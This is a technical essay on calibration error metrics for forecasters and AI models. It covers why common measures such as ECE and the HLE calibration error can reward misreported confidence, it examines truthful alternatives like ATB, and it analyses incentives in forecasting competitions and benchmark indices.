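U-calibration error uses proper scores to compare the forecasts with a constant forecast chosen with hindsight. Each proper score corresponds to some decision that a user might face. If the U-calibration error is low, no user who trusted the forecasts would have done much better with the base rate.

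Honesty is optimal under each of these scores, but not always under the formula, which selects the score after the outcomes are known. The formula therefore picks the user for whom the honest forecasts did worst by chance. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that a forecaster can protect itself by exaggerating its uncertainty. In the paper's example, half of the events have a true probability of 20% and half have 80%, and the forecaster does better by stating 40% and 60%.

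Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain for each of 200 days, and each user carries an umbrella when the forecast is above a personal threshold. By luck, it rains on 24 of the 100 days with a 20% chance. A user with a threshold of 21% who follows the honest forecasts leaves the umbrella at home on those days. If this user had followed the base rate of about 50% instead, they would have carried it every day, which would have been slightly better because it rained on more than 21% of those 100 days. The honest forecaster therefore gets a positive error.

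If the forecaster states 40% and 60%, that user carries the umbrella every day, which is also the best choice given only the base rate. A user with a threshold of 41% still leaves it at home on the drier days, and would regret this only if it rained on more than 41 of those days. Over 200 days, the exaggerated forecasts have a U-calibration error of exactly zero more than 99.9% of the time.

But the exaggerated forecasts are worse for a user whose threshold for carrying an umbrella is 30%. This user carries it on the drier days instead of leaving it at home, as they would have done with honest forecasts. The U-calibration error doesn't include this loss, because it compares the forecasts only with a constant forecast, not with what the forecaster knew.

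Qiao and Zhao prove that no calibration error can fully avoid this conflict when events depend on earlier ones. Suppose an error stays small for a forecaster who always states 50% on fair coin tosses, and also limits the regret of every user. Then, on some sequence of T events, an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to T, while a dishonest forecaster can keep it to about √T.

Qiao and Zhao's proof uses probabilities very close to 50% that move up slightly after each "yes" and down slightly after each "no", in ever smaller steps. At the end, there is a threshold where every event with a probability just below it happened and every event with a probability just above it did not. A user with that threshold who trusted the honest forecasts would have made the wrong decision every time. A forecaster can avoid this by stating 50% throughout. The sequence has to be finely tuned,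 and they show that a little random noise in the probabilities makes possible an error measure that gives forecasters much less incentive to misreport.

### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error alongside accuracy, based on the confidence that a model states with each answer. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure and writes out the formula:

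RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − c_k)² )

RMS stands for root mean square. N is the number of questions, n_k is the number in bin k, a_k is the share of those answered correctly, and c_k is their average stated confidence. Squaring the gaps between a_k and c_k gives large gaps more weight than they have in expected calibration error (ECE). Benchmarks usually report the result in percentage points.

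When the benchmark came out, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported calibration errors above 70 for every model tested. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked and revised the questions, tested Gemini 3 Pro on the original and corrected versions. The table's last column shows what a model with the same accuracy would score if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
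|---|---|---|---|
| All, original | 40.4% | 56 | 60 |
| All, corrected | 48.2% | 49 | 52 |
| Revised questions only, before revision | 19.0% | 74 | 81 |
| Revised questions only, after revision | 48.9% | 45 | 51 |

Gemini 3 Pro's calibration errors are only slightly lower than those of a model that always states 100% confidence. The error also falls when accuracy rises, even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. A model that got 75% right and always stated 100% would have a calibration error of about 25. Lower calibration errors on this benchmark therefore show that newer models are better at judging when they might be wrong only if the errors fall by more than the gain in accuracy explains.

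Mistakes in the benchmark account for some of the apparent overconfidence. On the questions the project revised, the corrections alone cut the calibration error from 74 to 45. HLE-Diamond, the newer version of the benchmark, doesn't seem to have a published calibration error.

The base-rate strategy would do very well on this measure. If all equal confidences went into one bin, a model that got 40% of answers right and always stated 40% would score 0. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, uses an implementation from 2022 with its default settings. It sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins of about 100, which spreads equal confidences over many bins. The share of right answers in a bin of 100 typically differs from 40% by about 5 percentage points, so the model would score about 5 instead of 0.

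An honest model with the same accuracy might be 70% sure of half its answers and 10% sure of the rest. It would score about 4, which is only 1 point better, even though a user could see from its reports which answers are seven times as likely to be right. It has this slight advantage because the bins are of equal size and the formula squares the gaps, a combination that one of the truthful replacements in the next section also relies on. A developer starting from an error of 56 could get almost all of the possible improvement by having the model state its average accuracy every time.

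The bin size also affects the score. *TCSAlgBench* uses bins of 40 because it has only 398 problems. An honest model that was 50% sure of every proof would score about 8 with bins of 40 and about 5 with bins of 100. Small differences in score between benchmarks may therefore come from the bin size.

Kalai and colleagues object to using this calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of 0, while a model that always answers correctly and states 0% confidence has the worst possible error of 100. They add that some users ignore warnings about low confidence, so it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers. The model that always answers wrongly would be easy to spot on Humanity's Last Exam because its accuracy would be zero, but someone who looked only at the calibration error would miss it.

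Lu and colleagues describe a milder version of this trick that could be harder to notice. Suppose a model is 50% sure of its best answer to each question. It can replace that answer with one it thinks has a 10% chance of being right, and honestly state 10%. Luck changes the number of right answers less at 10% than at 50%, so the expected error in bins of 100 answers falls from about 5 to about 3.

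### Rankings that change with the number of bins

The choice of bins can also reverse a ranking. In the 1,000-question example, suppose an honest model reports its true probabilities, which run from 0.1% to 100%, and another model states 52% on every question. The second model's expected error is about 0.02 regardless of the number of bins. The honest model's is about 0.015 with two bins, 0.03 with ten and 0.1 with 100, so it ranks first with two bins but second with ten or more.

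Lu and colleagues found a similar reversal in real models. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, and saved checkpoints during training. They then adjusted each checkpoint's confidence using separate images, a standard step that made the models roughly calibrated. They calculated ECE on 5,000 test images and compared the checkpoints' ranking by ECE with their ranking by classification error, the share of images a checkpoint got wrong. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

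| Number of bins | Checkpoints of one model | Checkpoints of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 0.60 |

More accurate checkpoints of the same model almost always looked better calibrated with 2,000 bins, but tended to look slightly worse calibrated with five. Across nine models, the relationship between accuracy and apparent calibration weakened but didn't reverse.

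Chance variation within bins probably explains much of this. With 2,000 bins, each bin holds only 2.5 images on average, so the error mostly reflects how unpredictable the individual outcomes are. Outcomes vary less for a checkpoint that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time than for one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time, so the first gets a lower error although both are calibrated. With five bins, most of this variation averages out, and the remaining error comes mainly from the checkpoints' small miscalibration, which need not be related to accuracy.

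Lu and colleagues regard the reversal as an artifact of calibration errors that reward misreporting. I think the evidence for this is mixed. A calibration error doesn't have to agree with accuracy, and the correlation for one of their own truthful errors also fell from 0.998 to 0.27 when they reduced the bins from 2,000 to five, although another stayed above 0.88. The stronger evidence against ECE is that its rankings depend on the number of bins. For checkpoints of one model, the rankings with 2,000 bins and with five bins had a correlation of −0.29. Someone choosing a checkpoint by ECE could therefore get a very different one by changing the number of bins, which many reports don't mention.

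Lu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to language models whose confidence remains poorly calibrated after training. In the study of open conjectures, the model was overconfident in every band, so merging the bands would leave its ECE unchanged. The number of bins matters most when the models are close to calibrated and the differences between them are small.

An auditor can check whether the ranking depends on the number of bins by recalculating it with several different numbers. The auditor can also simulate outcomes from each model's stated probabilities and recalculate the error, which gives the error a perfectly calibrated model with the same reports would get by chance. If the real error is no larger, it provides no evidence of miscalibration, and another model's error may be lower only because its reports were less specific.

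## Choosing a calibration error that rewards honesty

The usual calibration errors can give a better score to a model that reports its average accuracy on every question than to one that reports its actual estimate for each. Hartline and colleagues remove that advantage with a small change to the calculation. The change works if the model submits all its reports before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent.

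### Why dividing by bin size invites misreporting

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to four independent events. The evaluator puts reports below 50% in one bin and the rest in another, then calculates a squared version of binned ECE:

squared binned error = Σ (n_k / T) × (r_k − f_k)²

The symbols are those of binned ECE, so r_k is a bin's average report and f_k is the share of its events that happened.

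If the model reports honestly, r_k and f_k differ only by chance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability b has variance b(1 − b), so the four variances are 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Averaging two outcomes divides the sum of their variances by 4, so the expected squared gap is 0.10 in each bin and for the whole test. If the model instead hides what it knows by stating 50% for every event, all four reports fall into one bin, and the expected squared gap is 0.80 / 16 = 0.05, half of what it is under honest reporting.

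The model gains by changing which events share a bin. Its reports determine the grouping, and a larger bin averages out more of the chance variation in outcomes. Honest reports would be best if the evaluator had fixed the grouping in advance.

Hartline and colleagues stop dividing by bin size. They add up the gaps in each bin, square the total, and divide the whole sum by T²:

unnormalized binned squared error = (1/T²) × Σ over bins of (Σ (r_t − y_t))²

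Here r_t is the report on event t, and y_t is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For honest reports, the total gap in each bin has a variance of 0.40, so the expected error is 0.80 / 16 = 0.05. For the constant 50% report, the total gap in the single bin has a variance of 0.80, so the expected error is again 0.05 and the misreport gain is now zero.

The same calculation works for any reports. If b_t is the model's belief about event t, then:

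expected error = (1/T²) × Σ over bins of (Σ (r_t − b_t))² + (1/T²) × Σ b_t(1 − b_t)

The left-hand term is the bias that the reports introduce, which is zero for an honest model and never negative. The right-hand term comes from chance and depends on neither the reports nor the bins. The variances of the independent outcomes add up to 0.80 whether the evaluator groups the four events together, in pairs or not at all. No misreport can therefore give a lower expected error than honest reporting. If the model reports 60% for all four events, its reports total 0.4 more than its beliefs, which adds 0.16 / 16 = 0.01 to the expected error.

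The bins can depend on the reports in any way, and the evaluator can draw them at random, but they can't depend on the outcomes. An evaluator who tries several numbers of bins and publishes the most flattering result loses the guarantee, because the choice of bins then depends on the outcomes.

### Two ways to choose the bins

A truthful metric can still be a poor test of calibration. If all answers go in one bin, the unnormalized error measures only whether the average report matches the overall frequency. A model could state 10% confidence on half its answers and 90% on the other half, get 50% right in both halves, and have an error close to zero.

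The *quantile-binned squared error* sorts the reports from lowest to highest, breaks ties at random, and cuts the list into bins of equal size. Hartline and colleagues set the number of bins to about the cube root of the number of questions, so 1,000 questions go into ten bins of 100. Because the bins are all the same size, dividing by that size would rescale the error without changing the incentive.

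The calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam comes close to this design because it squares the gaps and puts about 100 answers in each bin. Without its square root, it would be truthful for a fixed set of answers, except when the last bin has a different number of answers from the others. The square root restores some incentive to gamble, as it does in ForecastBench's Brier Index.

The *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB) splits reports into two bins, those below a boundary q and the rest. ATB is the unnormalized squared error averaged over q drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

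Suppose a model states 20% and 60% on two answers that turn out to be wrong, and 90% on one that is right. The gaps between report and outcome are 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1. Moving the boundary from 0 to 1 gives four cases:

| Boundary q | Total gap below q | Total gap at or above q | Sum of squares | Share of boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
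| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

The weighted average of the sums is 0.458. Dividing by 3² gives an ATB of about 0.051.

Two bins are enough because the boundary between them moves. The model that states 10% and 90% but is always right half the time has an ATB of about 0.064 on a long test, since every boundary between 0.1 and 0.9 separates its underconfident answers from its overconfident ones. More generally, the smooth calibration error weights the gaps by a function that changes gradually with the stated probability, and any such function can be built from steps that each jump at one boundary. Hartline and colleagues use this to prove that ATB is always at least two-ninths of the square of the smooth calibration error, so ATB can't be near zero when the smooth calibration error is large.

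ATB also avoids the sudden jumps of ECE. When a model reports 49.9% confidence in a right answer and 50.1% in a wrong one, its ECE is about 0.5 but its ATB is 0.00025. Calculating ATB takes little more than sorting the reports.

### How much honesty gains

For a fixed set of questions, some misreports do as well as honesty. If the true probabilities of two events are 25% and 75%, reporting those probabilities and reporting 50% for both have the same expected ATB of 0.094. A constant report ties with honesty only if it equals the average belief for exactly those questions, which a language model that answers questions one at a time doesn't know. Hartline and colleagues prove that every misreport does worse than honesty if the evaluator draws the questions at random and the model must choose how to report beforehand.

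A model that always states 50% may not do much worse than an honest one. With questions drawn at random, a calibrated model's expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by T, the number of questions. In the earlier example, with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected Brier score is 0.2407 for the honest model and 0.25 for the model that always states 50%. With 100 questions, their expected ATBs are 0.00241 and 0.00250, a difference of only about 4%.

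On a single test, random variation is much larger than this difference, so the constant reports get the lower ATB roughly half the time. A longer test doesn't help, because the difference and the random variation shrink at the same rate. With the Brier score, the difference between the same two models reaches two standard errors after about 400 questions.

A small miscalibration also outweighs a lot of knowledge. For any model, the expected ATB is:

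Brier score / T + (1 − 1/T) × (the ATB on an unlimited number of questions)

When the model is calibrated, knowledge about individual questions affects only the Brier term, which shrinks toward zero as T grows, while the other term remains. If the informed model overstates every probability by slightly more than 1 percentage point, its expected ATB on 100 questions is worse than that of always answering 50%. On 10,000 questions, overstating by about 0.1 percentage points is enough.

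This is reasonable, since a calibration error should reflect the informed model's slight miscalibration, but it means that a developer who selects models by ATB alone could end up with one that states its average accuracy every time. Lu and colleagues prove that a truthful error never ranks a calibrated model below a less informative calibrated one in expectation, but their guarantee for imperfect models requires the miscalibration to be small compared with the difference in knowledge. A truthful calibration error should therefore be used alongside a score for informativeness.

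### Several possible answers

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of many classes, and a calibration error has to combine them. Lu and colleagues' *classwise error* treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows a cat. For each class, it compares the stated probabilities with the actual answers, then it averages the unnormalized squared errors across classes. Reporting honest probabilities is optimal for every class, so it is also optimal for the average.

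Most evaluations look only at the class with the highest reported probability, so a model can look better calibrated by replacing its best answer with one whose correctness is easier to predict. Suppose a classifier assigns each of n images a 50% probability of being a cat, 25% a fox, 25% a dog and 0% a wolf. If it reports these probabilities, its top answer is right half the time and its expected squared error is 0.25/n. If it instead reports 25% for all four animals and the tie-breaking rule picks "fox", its top answer is right a quarter of the time, as reported, and its expected squared error falls to 0.1875/n.

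The *corrected confidence error* adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right and the model states q, the expected error becomes (1 − q²)/n. That is 0.75/n for "cat" and 0.94/n for "fox", so the model does best by choosing its likeliest answer and stating its real confidence. Damani and colleagues used the same idea when they added one point to their Brier reward for a correct answer. The correction is at most 1/n, so on a long test the metric still measures calibration.

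This version also suits a language model that gives one answer and one confidence. If the model deliberately gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence, its expected error is 1/n, the highest possible for any honestly stated confidence.

Lu and colleagues tested whether these errors give steadier rankings than ECE. They ranked the image-classifier checkpoints described earlier, once with 2,000 bins and once with five, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

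| Calibration error | Checkpoints of one model | Checkpoints of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.29 | 0.62 |
| Squared confidence error, uncorrected | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Corrected confidence error | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Classwise error | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The classwise error is clearly the most stable, but truthfulness can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected confidence error is just as truthful and its rankings of one model's checkpoints still changed a great deal. With five bins, the confidence errors depend on five squared totals, each heavily affected by chance, while the classwise error averages five bins for each of 100 classes.

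The rankings are also stable partly because the metrics measure something other than calibration. For a calibrated classifier, the expected classwise error is proportional to the Brier score, whatever the number of bins. The corrected confidence error directly includes the share of wrong answers, so it agrees with accuracy partly by construction. The checkpoints were close to calibrated, so an evaluator who already had their Brier scores would have learned little from the new rankings.

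### When results arrive between reports

ATB loses its guarantee if the model sees results while it is still making predictions. The forecaster in the three-event blocks could cancel past gaps caused by bad luck because it knew exactly what they were.

Haghtalab and colleagues take that knowledge away. Their *subsampled smooth calibration error* keeps or drops each event by a coin toss, calculates the smooth calibration error on the events that remain, and averages over all selections. With 100 blocks, the honest forecaster's average error per event is about 0.009. The forecaster who misreports now gets about 0.009 too, because randomly dropping events upsets the balance between its hits and misses.

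In other cases, misreporting can still lower a forecaster's expected error, but only by a limited factor. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable error, even when events depend on earlier events. They don't give the size of the constant in their theorem.

Qiao and Zhao wanted an error that also protects people who use the forecasts to make decisions. For each threshold, their *step calibration error* adds up the gaps for all forecasts at or below it. The error is the largest of these totals. It removes the reward for exaggerated uncertainty that they found in the U-calibration error. In the umbrella example, rain falls on about 20 of the 100 drier days. A forecaster who states 40% on those days has a total gap of about 20, compared with about 5 for an honest forecaster over the whole period.

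With the same random dropping of events, the step calibration error is truthful up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. When outcomes depend on earlier ones, Qiao and Zhao's impossibility result rules out a comparable guarantee for any error that protects every user. They avoid this limit by assuming some random noise in the true probabilities. The factor then grows very slowly as the noise shrinks, in proportion to √log(1/c) for noise of size c.

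Hartline and colleagues had left open whether any sequential calibration error could be exactly truthful. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that none can, even when outcomes are independent. The proof assumes only that the error approaches zero for calibrated reports as the test grows and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones.

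Suppose a forecaster predicts the chance of heads on ten fair coin tosses, then the chance of ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that every toss comes up tails. In that case, an honest forecaster will have stated 50% for ten events that didn't happen and 100% for ten that did, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps stating 50% for the certain events, half of its 20 forecasts come true and its record looks perfect. By misreporting only after ten tails, it lowers its expected error without raising its error in any other case.

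That argument works only if the error doesn't depend on the order of the reports. Gokul and colleagues extend it by changing a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one, entry by entry. The expected error must rise at some step, and at that step there is a possible history after which a forecaster would gain by misreporting.

This proof guarantees only a tiny gain. With 100 events and fair coins, the gain is about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference in expected error between the calibrated and miscalibrated records. Qiao and Zhao's result involves a much larger gain, but it applies only to calibration errors that protect every decision-maker.

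Gokul and colleagues also construct calibration errors that are almost exactly truthful. One version subtracts an allowance for luck from the smooth calibration error, sets any negative result to zero, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. If the allowance is T^(−1/4), the misreport gain as a share of the total error shrinks faster than any power of 1/T.

The allowance weakens the penalty for miscalibration. It is 0.10 for 10,000 questions, so a model could overstate every probability by 10 percentage points and lose only through the Brier term. Even with a million questions, the allowance is about 0.03. On tests of ordinary length, this metric is mostly a scaled-down Brier score with an extra penalty for severe miscalibration. The guarantee also applies only to sufficiently long sequences, and the theorem doesn't specify a length, so it remains unproved that either this error or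 the subsampled one keeps the misreport gain small on a test of, say, 500 questions.

If an evaluator can't collect all the reports before revealing results, they can calculate ATB separately for each round of questions and average the values, so that no report can offset bad luck in an earlier round. But a calibrated model's error then no longer approaches zero as rounds accumulate. With one question per round, ATB is the Brier score.

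### What the auditor must check

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Benchmarks often ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. The sum of the group variances then depends on how the questions are grouped, so a model can gain by putting related questions in different groups.

Suppose two questions depend on the same ambiguous sentence, so a model will get both right or both wrong, and the model is 50% sure of its reading. If it honestly states 50% on each, its two gaps always have the same sign and share a bin, and its ATB is 0.25. If it states 21% on one and 79% on the other, many bin boundaries fall between them, and its ATB drops to 0.20 whether its reading is right or wrong.

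The evaluator can prevent this by dividing the test into groups that contain at most one question from each source, then averaging the ATB of the groups. Honesty is optimal within each group and therefore for the average. The Brier score doesn't need this precaution, because it scores each question separately and adds up the results.

Questions with nothing in common can still be dependent from the model's point of view. If a model is unsure how good it is at chemistry, one wrong answer in chemistry is evidence that its others are wrong too. The proof requires independence under the beliefs of whoever chooses the reports, and separating questions by source doesn't ensure that.

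The auditor should also check whether anyone adjusts the calibration error before ranking models. An evaluator might want to subtract the error that a calibrated model would be expected to have by chance, (1/T²) × Σ r_t(1 − r_t), so that perfect calibration scores zero on average. But that amount depends on the reports and is largest at 50%. In the four-event example, the honest reports would then have an expected error of 0, while a constant 50% would have a lower one, −0.0125. The amount is still useful for judging a single model's error, as long as nobody subtracts it before ranking the models.

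Finally, every model has to be scored on the same questions, and the recorded outcomes have to be right. A truthful calibration error protects no better than the Brier score against a model that skips hard questions or a grader that accepts wrong answers.

### Brier score, calibration error or both

The Brier score is the better choice for training, selecting or ranking models on the same questions. It rewards both calibration and knowledge, makes honesty strictly optimal on every question, and works even if outcomes are related or arrive between reports.

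A truthful calibration error measures only whether users can take a stated confidence of 70% at face value, which the Brier score can't show by itself. The two measures can disagree sharply. In the table below, a model answers 500 questions, each equally likely to be an easy one that it gets right 90% of the time or a hard one that it gets right 50% of the time.

| Stated confidence (easy, hard) | Expected Brier score | Expected ATB |
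|---|---|---|
| Honest: 90%, 50% | 0.170 | 0.0003 |
| Constant: 70%, 70% | 0.210 | 0.0004 |
| Overconfident: 95%, 60% | 0.176 | 0.0051 |

The overconfident reports do nearly as well as the honest ones on the Brier score. ATB shows that they would mislead someone who took them literally, but it barely distinguishes the honest reports from the uninformative ones. An evaluator who publishes results for others to use should therefore give both numbers. A developer who needs a single target can add ATB to the Brier score. Honesty is still strictly optimal under the sum when the outcomes are independent, and the sum penalizes consistent overconfidence more than the Brier score alone does.

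If the model also chooses its answers, neither the Brier score nor ATB is safe to use alone. The evaluator can add a point to the Brier reward for each correct answer and use the corrected confidence error to check calibration.

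## Checking averages, composite indices and leaderboards

To rank models on a leaderboard, an evaluator who publishes a Brier score and a calibration error has to combine them into one number. Combining scores can bring back an incentive to misreport that each score had removed on its own.

A weighted average of proper scores gives no incentive to misreport, as long as the weights are positive and don't depend on the reports or the outcomes. Honest reporting maximizes each expected score, so it also maximizes their weighted average, which is the expected value of the combined score. Several other common ways of combining scores don't have this property.

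Suppose an evaluator turns the squared error into a skill score, 1 − error/0.25, so that always stating 50% earns zero. If a model's belief is 70%, its expected score is 0.16 for reporting 70% and −0.20 for reporting 100%. If the evaluator then counts each negative score as zero, the expected scores become 0.45 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. Clipping removes the penalty for confident errors that had made honest reporting the best strategy.

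Taking the best of several runs is worse. If the evaluator keeps the run with the lower squared error, a model can report 0% in one run and 100% in the other and get an error of zero, regardless of its forecasting ability. Honest reports in both runs would have an expected error of 0.21.

Dividing a model's score by the total for all entrants can reward misreporting. Suppose two models are each scored as 1 minus their squared error, and each score is divided by the sum of the two. If one model believes an event has a 90% chance and its rival reports 90%, an honest report gets the model half of the total. Reporting 80% gets it 50.9% on average. When the event doesn't happen, the rival scores only 0.19, so the sum is small and the same gain in score raises the model's share by more. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that this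 division pushes reports toward the less likely outcome. Subtracting the rivals' average score, as Metaculus does, avoids the problem because a model's report can't affect the amount subtracted.

### Prizes for first place

Suppose two models forecast one event, the model with the lower squared error wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Model A reports 60%, and model B's estimate is also 60%. If B reports 60%, it ties and wins half the time. If B reports 61%, its error is lower whenever the event happens, so it wins with probability 0.6. The misreport raises B's chance of winning by 0.1 and its expected squared error by only 0.0001.

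Stating 100% would win just as often. If the rival also estimates 60%, each model gains by reporting slightly more than the other, until both state 100%. Neither then gains by lowering its report, because a lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a probability of 0.4, while a tie gives each model a 0.5 chance of winning.

The gain from misreporting can be much larger when forecasters' beliefs differ. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes 80% and the other reports 90%. The first wins with probability 0.2 by honestly reporting 80%, and with probability 0.8 by reporting anything above 90%.

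Forecasters do act on this incentive. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, runs one every year on US college basketball. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modeled the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. How a forecaster misreports depends on the standings, since a leader such as MacKay does better by being cautious.

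A long list of events doesn't always make these distortions negligible, though organizers often assume it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds conditions under which forecasters misreport in equilibrium even with many events. These conditions are hard to meet when skills differ, because the scores diverge and the weaker forecaster drops out of contention. *ForecastBench* and similar tests have hundreds of questions, and a clearly better forecaster has little reason to gamble on them. According to the paper, its result is likely to matter most for geopolitical tournaments with a moderate number of events and for data science contests with noisy leaderboards.

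A lottery can restore honesty. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner makes honesty strictly better than every misreport, because there are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many possible winners. Their mechanism for n forecasters, called ELF, instead gives each of them a chance of winning:

chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

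The scores must come from a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the squared error. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1, and each chance rises linearly with that forecaster's own score. In the example with two beliefs of 60% and an honest rival, a model now wins with probability 0.50 if it reports its beliefs honestly and 0.42 if it states 100%.

The drawback of this lottery is that its winner is nearly random. With n models, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so the best of 36 would win at most 5.6% of the time. A variant called I-ELF runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the model that wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best model's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose every event has a 60% chance of happening, and one model predicts 60%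 while another predicts 50%. Choosing the winner by total Brier score picks the better model 95% of the time after about 260 events, whereas I-ELF needs about 27,000 events to be as reliable.

Other theorists accept slightly dishonest reports in return for a more reliable winner. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) calls a contest approximately truthful if every report further than a set distance from the forecaster's belief is dominated, meaning that some other report is always at least as good and sometimes better. This condition limits the size of the misstatement itself, while a limit on the gain from misreporting does not. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the approach to events that depend on each other. An organizer who doesn't need a single winner can more easily pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper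 score.

Developers face the same incentive when they choose which model to enter. Suppose the leader has 72 points. One checkpoint would score 70 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another would score 69 with a standard deviation of 4. The second checkpoint is weaker on average but has a 23% chance of taking first place, compared with 2% for the first.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

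The Intelligence Index is a fixed weighted average, so its incentives come from its components. Artificial Analysis describes nine of them for version 5.0.1. The table shows how each treats a failed attempt compared with no attempt.

| Components | Weight | Effect of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond, CritPt (physics problems), GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 25% | Zero, the same as no answer |
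| Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science | 25% | Zero, the same as no attempt |
| FrontierCode, AutomationBench-AA | 20% | Can cancel credit earned on the same task |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Depends on the model's other answers |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Depends partly on comparisons with other models |

On half of the index, therefore, a failed attempt scores no worse than no attempt. This is reasonable for the terminal tasks, where a test suite checks the work and an unlikely attempt may succeed. It is less reasonable for the 25% that comes from answering questions, because a user could mistake a guess for knowledge. Models are prompted for a confidence score on HLE-Diamond, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

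FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA discourage recklessness without discouraging attempts. AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero if the model breaks any guardrail, and otherwise the share of objectives it completed. A model that has completed 60% of them and could complete another 20% can expect to gain by continuing only if the risk of breaking a guardrail is below 25%. A model that has completed none would score zero if it stopped, so breaking a guardrail can't lower its score.

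AA-Omniscience is the only component where a wrong answer can clearly leave a model below where an abstention would have. Its two parts, accuracy (10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%), apply to the same questions, so an auditor has to consider them together. Let c be the share of questions the model gets right and h its hallucination rate. On a long test, one more answer raises the expected total only if the model's belief in that answer is above

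t = 1 / (2(1 − c) + 1 − h)

With a hallucination rate of 50%, the threshold is 48% for a model that gets 20% right and 67% for one that gets half right. For Claude Fable 5.1, the threshold is about 105%. No confidence level can reach that, which is why the model's total could fall in the earlier example even though it got more questions right. Replacing both parts with the net score would set the threshold at 50% for every model.

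Artificial Analysis converts a model's AA-Briefcase rating to a score of (rating − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1. A model rated below 500 can therefore get worse without lowering its score. The reference model, GPT-5.5, is rated 1000, so the lower limit should rarely matter for leading models. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's contribution when it adds the model, so models added later can't change it.

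### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI also combines benchmarks, but it doesn't give them fixed weights. Epoch AI's *Methodology* models the expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the results. Raising an expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A benchmark's influence on a model's rating therefore depends on the benchmark's estimated α and noise, and on how close the model's capability is to the benchmark's difficulty.

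Epoch AI's index has no fixed weights, so nobody can give a simple percentage for the share of it that rewards guessing. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues reviewed tests from the same families as these three and found that they gave no credit for abstaining. Epoch AI's own processing adds no penalty for errors, so the index penalizes errors only where a component benchmark already does.

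Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing earns zero, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question. If it guesses the rest, it gets 55% right, which becomes 40% after rescaling. If it abstains on the rest, it gets 40% right, which becomes 20%.

Epoch AI also takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. This makes sense as a measure of what the model can do at its best, but it rewards variation. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly at each of four settings, and the runs are independent, the best of the four scores is about 55% on average.

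Developers can affect the index by leaving out results. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks use scores that developers report, and the capability estimate ignores missing scores rather than counting them as zero. Suppose two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on one and 50% on the other. These scores imply capabilities of about 150 and 140, so publishing only the better one raises the estimate from about 145 to 150. The gain is smaller when the model has many other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this bias and says it is reduced by Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome.

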